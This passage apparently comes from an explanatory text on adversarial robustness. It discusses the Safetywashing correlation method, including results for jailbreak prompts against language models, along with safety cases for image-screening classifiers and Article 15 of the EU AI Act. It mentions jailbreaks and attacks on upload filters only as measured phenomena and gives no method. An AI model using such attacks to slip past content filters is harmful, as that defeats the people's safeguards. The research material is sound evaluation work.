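Critics object to small datasets partly because researchers competing for another point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, still the most competitive benchmark, could be working on something more useful than images 32 pixels wide. Small datasets did make it practical for outsiders to re-test published defences, which is how the field learned that most of its early successes were illusory. Researchers now apply that lesson when they test language models, but they did not need to keep raising CIFAR-10 scores after learning it. The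 value of another point depends on whether the method that produced it also works elsewhere.

### Does robustness come with capability?

The most far-reaching objection to robustness research is that nobody needs to do it, because more capable models will be robust anyway. In one version, a superintelligent system would obviously not mistake a slightly altered image of a cat for a dog. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several "dubious" arguments for and against robustness research, and proposes measuring the relationship between robustness and capability instead. The title refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

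For language models, their method is:

1. Collect scores for many models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescale each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

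For m models without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% when the rankings agree completely and −100% when one reverses the other. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues simply used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. They describe values below 40% as low.

| Adversarial benchmark | Correlation with capability |
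|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (images) | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet, ε = 8/255 (images) | −41.8% |
| ANLI, questions written to fool older models (text) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, altered test questions (text) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people (text) | −31.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts found with gradients (text) | −28.4% |

The high correlation for ImageNet-A concerns ordinary errors, not adversarial examples. The PGD result seems to refute the claim that greater accuracy automatically brings robustness. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that such attacks measure something other than capability.

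The −41.8% correlation largely reflects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at a given level of technology, and is not evidence of what happens as the technology improves. More than four-fifths of the networks behind it are versions of four architectures, trained with many different perturbation budgets. Training with a tiny budget keeps clean accuracy high but gives little protection at 8/255, and training with a large budget does the reverse.

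The CIFAR-10 record shows how much the choice of models matters. Among the six adversarially trained networks in the table of selected RobustBench scores, the rankings by clean and robust accuracy differ only in the order of the two oldest:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) ≈ 94%

Adding the one ordinarily trained network, which has the highest clean accuracy and no robustness, changes this to

ρ = 1 − 6 × 44 / (7 × 48) ≈ 21%

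These are a few hand-picked networks, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field. But the same benchmark can evidently look like a measure of capability or of something separate, depending on which networks are compared.

A better test of the objection is whether networks became robust without deliberate effort, and they did not. Ordinary training has produced far more accurate and versatile image models since 2013, including CLIP, but small perturbations still fool them. The large gains in robustness came from adversarial training. Adversarial training then benefited greatly from better image generators, which other researchers had developed for other purposes, so general progress helped those who were already working on robustness.

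The text results deserve some caution too. The jailbreak prompts were fixed sets transferred from other models, so a set may fail against a model only because nobody adapted it to that model. A weak model may also appear safe only because it cannot follow a complicated prompt.

### Anomaly detection and the limits of correlation

Ren and colleagues give no correlation for anomaly detection because they excluded it, along with other areas they thought lacked well-established benchmarks. They mention that researchers in this area commonly compare detectors on the same classifier, which keeps capability constant. On OpenOOD's near anomalies for ImageNet, for example, changing only the scoring method raised AUROC from 55% to 78%, so a more capable classifier cannot explain the difference.

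Better underlying networks can also help, as OpenOOD found with DINOv2. To separate the two effects, researchers could apply one scoring method to many classifiers and correlate AUROC with clean accuracy. The answer might depend on the measure, as Ren and colleagues found for the related property of calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. On ImageNet, the correlation between calibration and accuracy was 98.5% using the Brier score and 15.2% using another common measure.

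A benchmark's correlation with capability also does not show whether the property it measures matters. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A problem can still be important when the correlation is high, because greater capability might improve the property too slowly or not far enough. Ren and colleagues' method is most useful for exposing false claims of progress, such as a developer presenting a higher ImageNet-A score as a safety achievement when the model is simply more accurate.

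### Robustness scores in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen pictures that customers upload, and claims in its safety case that nobody can get a forbidden picture through by altering it. Suppose also that the classifier has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as the network that held the CIFAR-10 record in 2024.

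The robustness score is evidence against the claim. The classifier got 26.29% of the images wrong, either unaltered or after AutoAttack changed them. An attacker who can choose among similar pictures would therefore need to try about four, on average, to fool it. The company could limit the number of uploads or have people check some of them, but the argument would then depend largely on those measures.

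Even a score of 99% would not be enough to establish safety. Attackers among the customers upload their own files, so they have no reason to stay within 8/255, and the test images may not resemble customers' pictures. The score would also be an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a safety case needs a lower bound. Results of this kind are therefore more useful for refuting a claim of safety than for supporting one.

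A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, but the company would still have to justify the perturbation budget and show that the certified label was correct. For an anomaly detector, the safety case must include results at the threshold the company actually uses, which AUROC does not give, and show that staff can handle the false alarms.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how people use it, so an image classifier does not become high-risk merely because attackers can fool it.

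The Act uses different terms from researchers. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which is closer to corruption robustness. The Article lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with data poisoning. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks.

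The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum score or required test. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A RobustBench score could therefore be part of a provider's evidence, but could not demonstrate compliance by itself. The provider would first have to explain why small pixel changes are a relevant threat to its system. The article also lists detecting and responding to attacks, so a provider might reasonably rely on monitoring or human review as well as a more robust classifier.

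These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).
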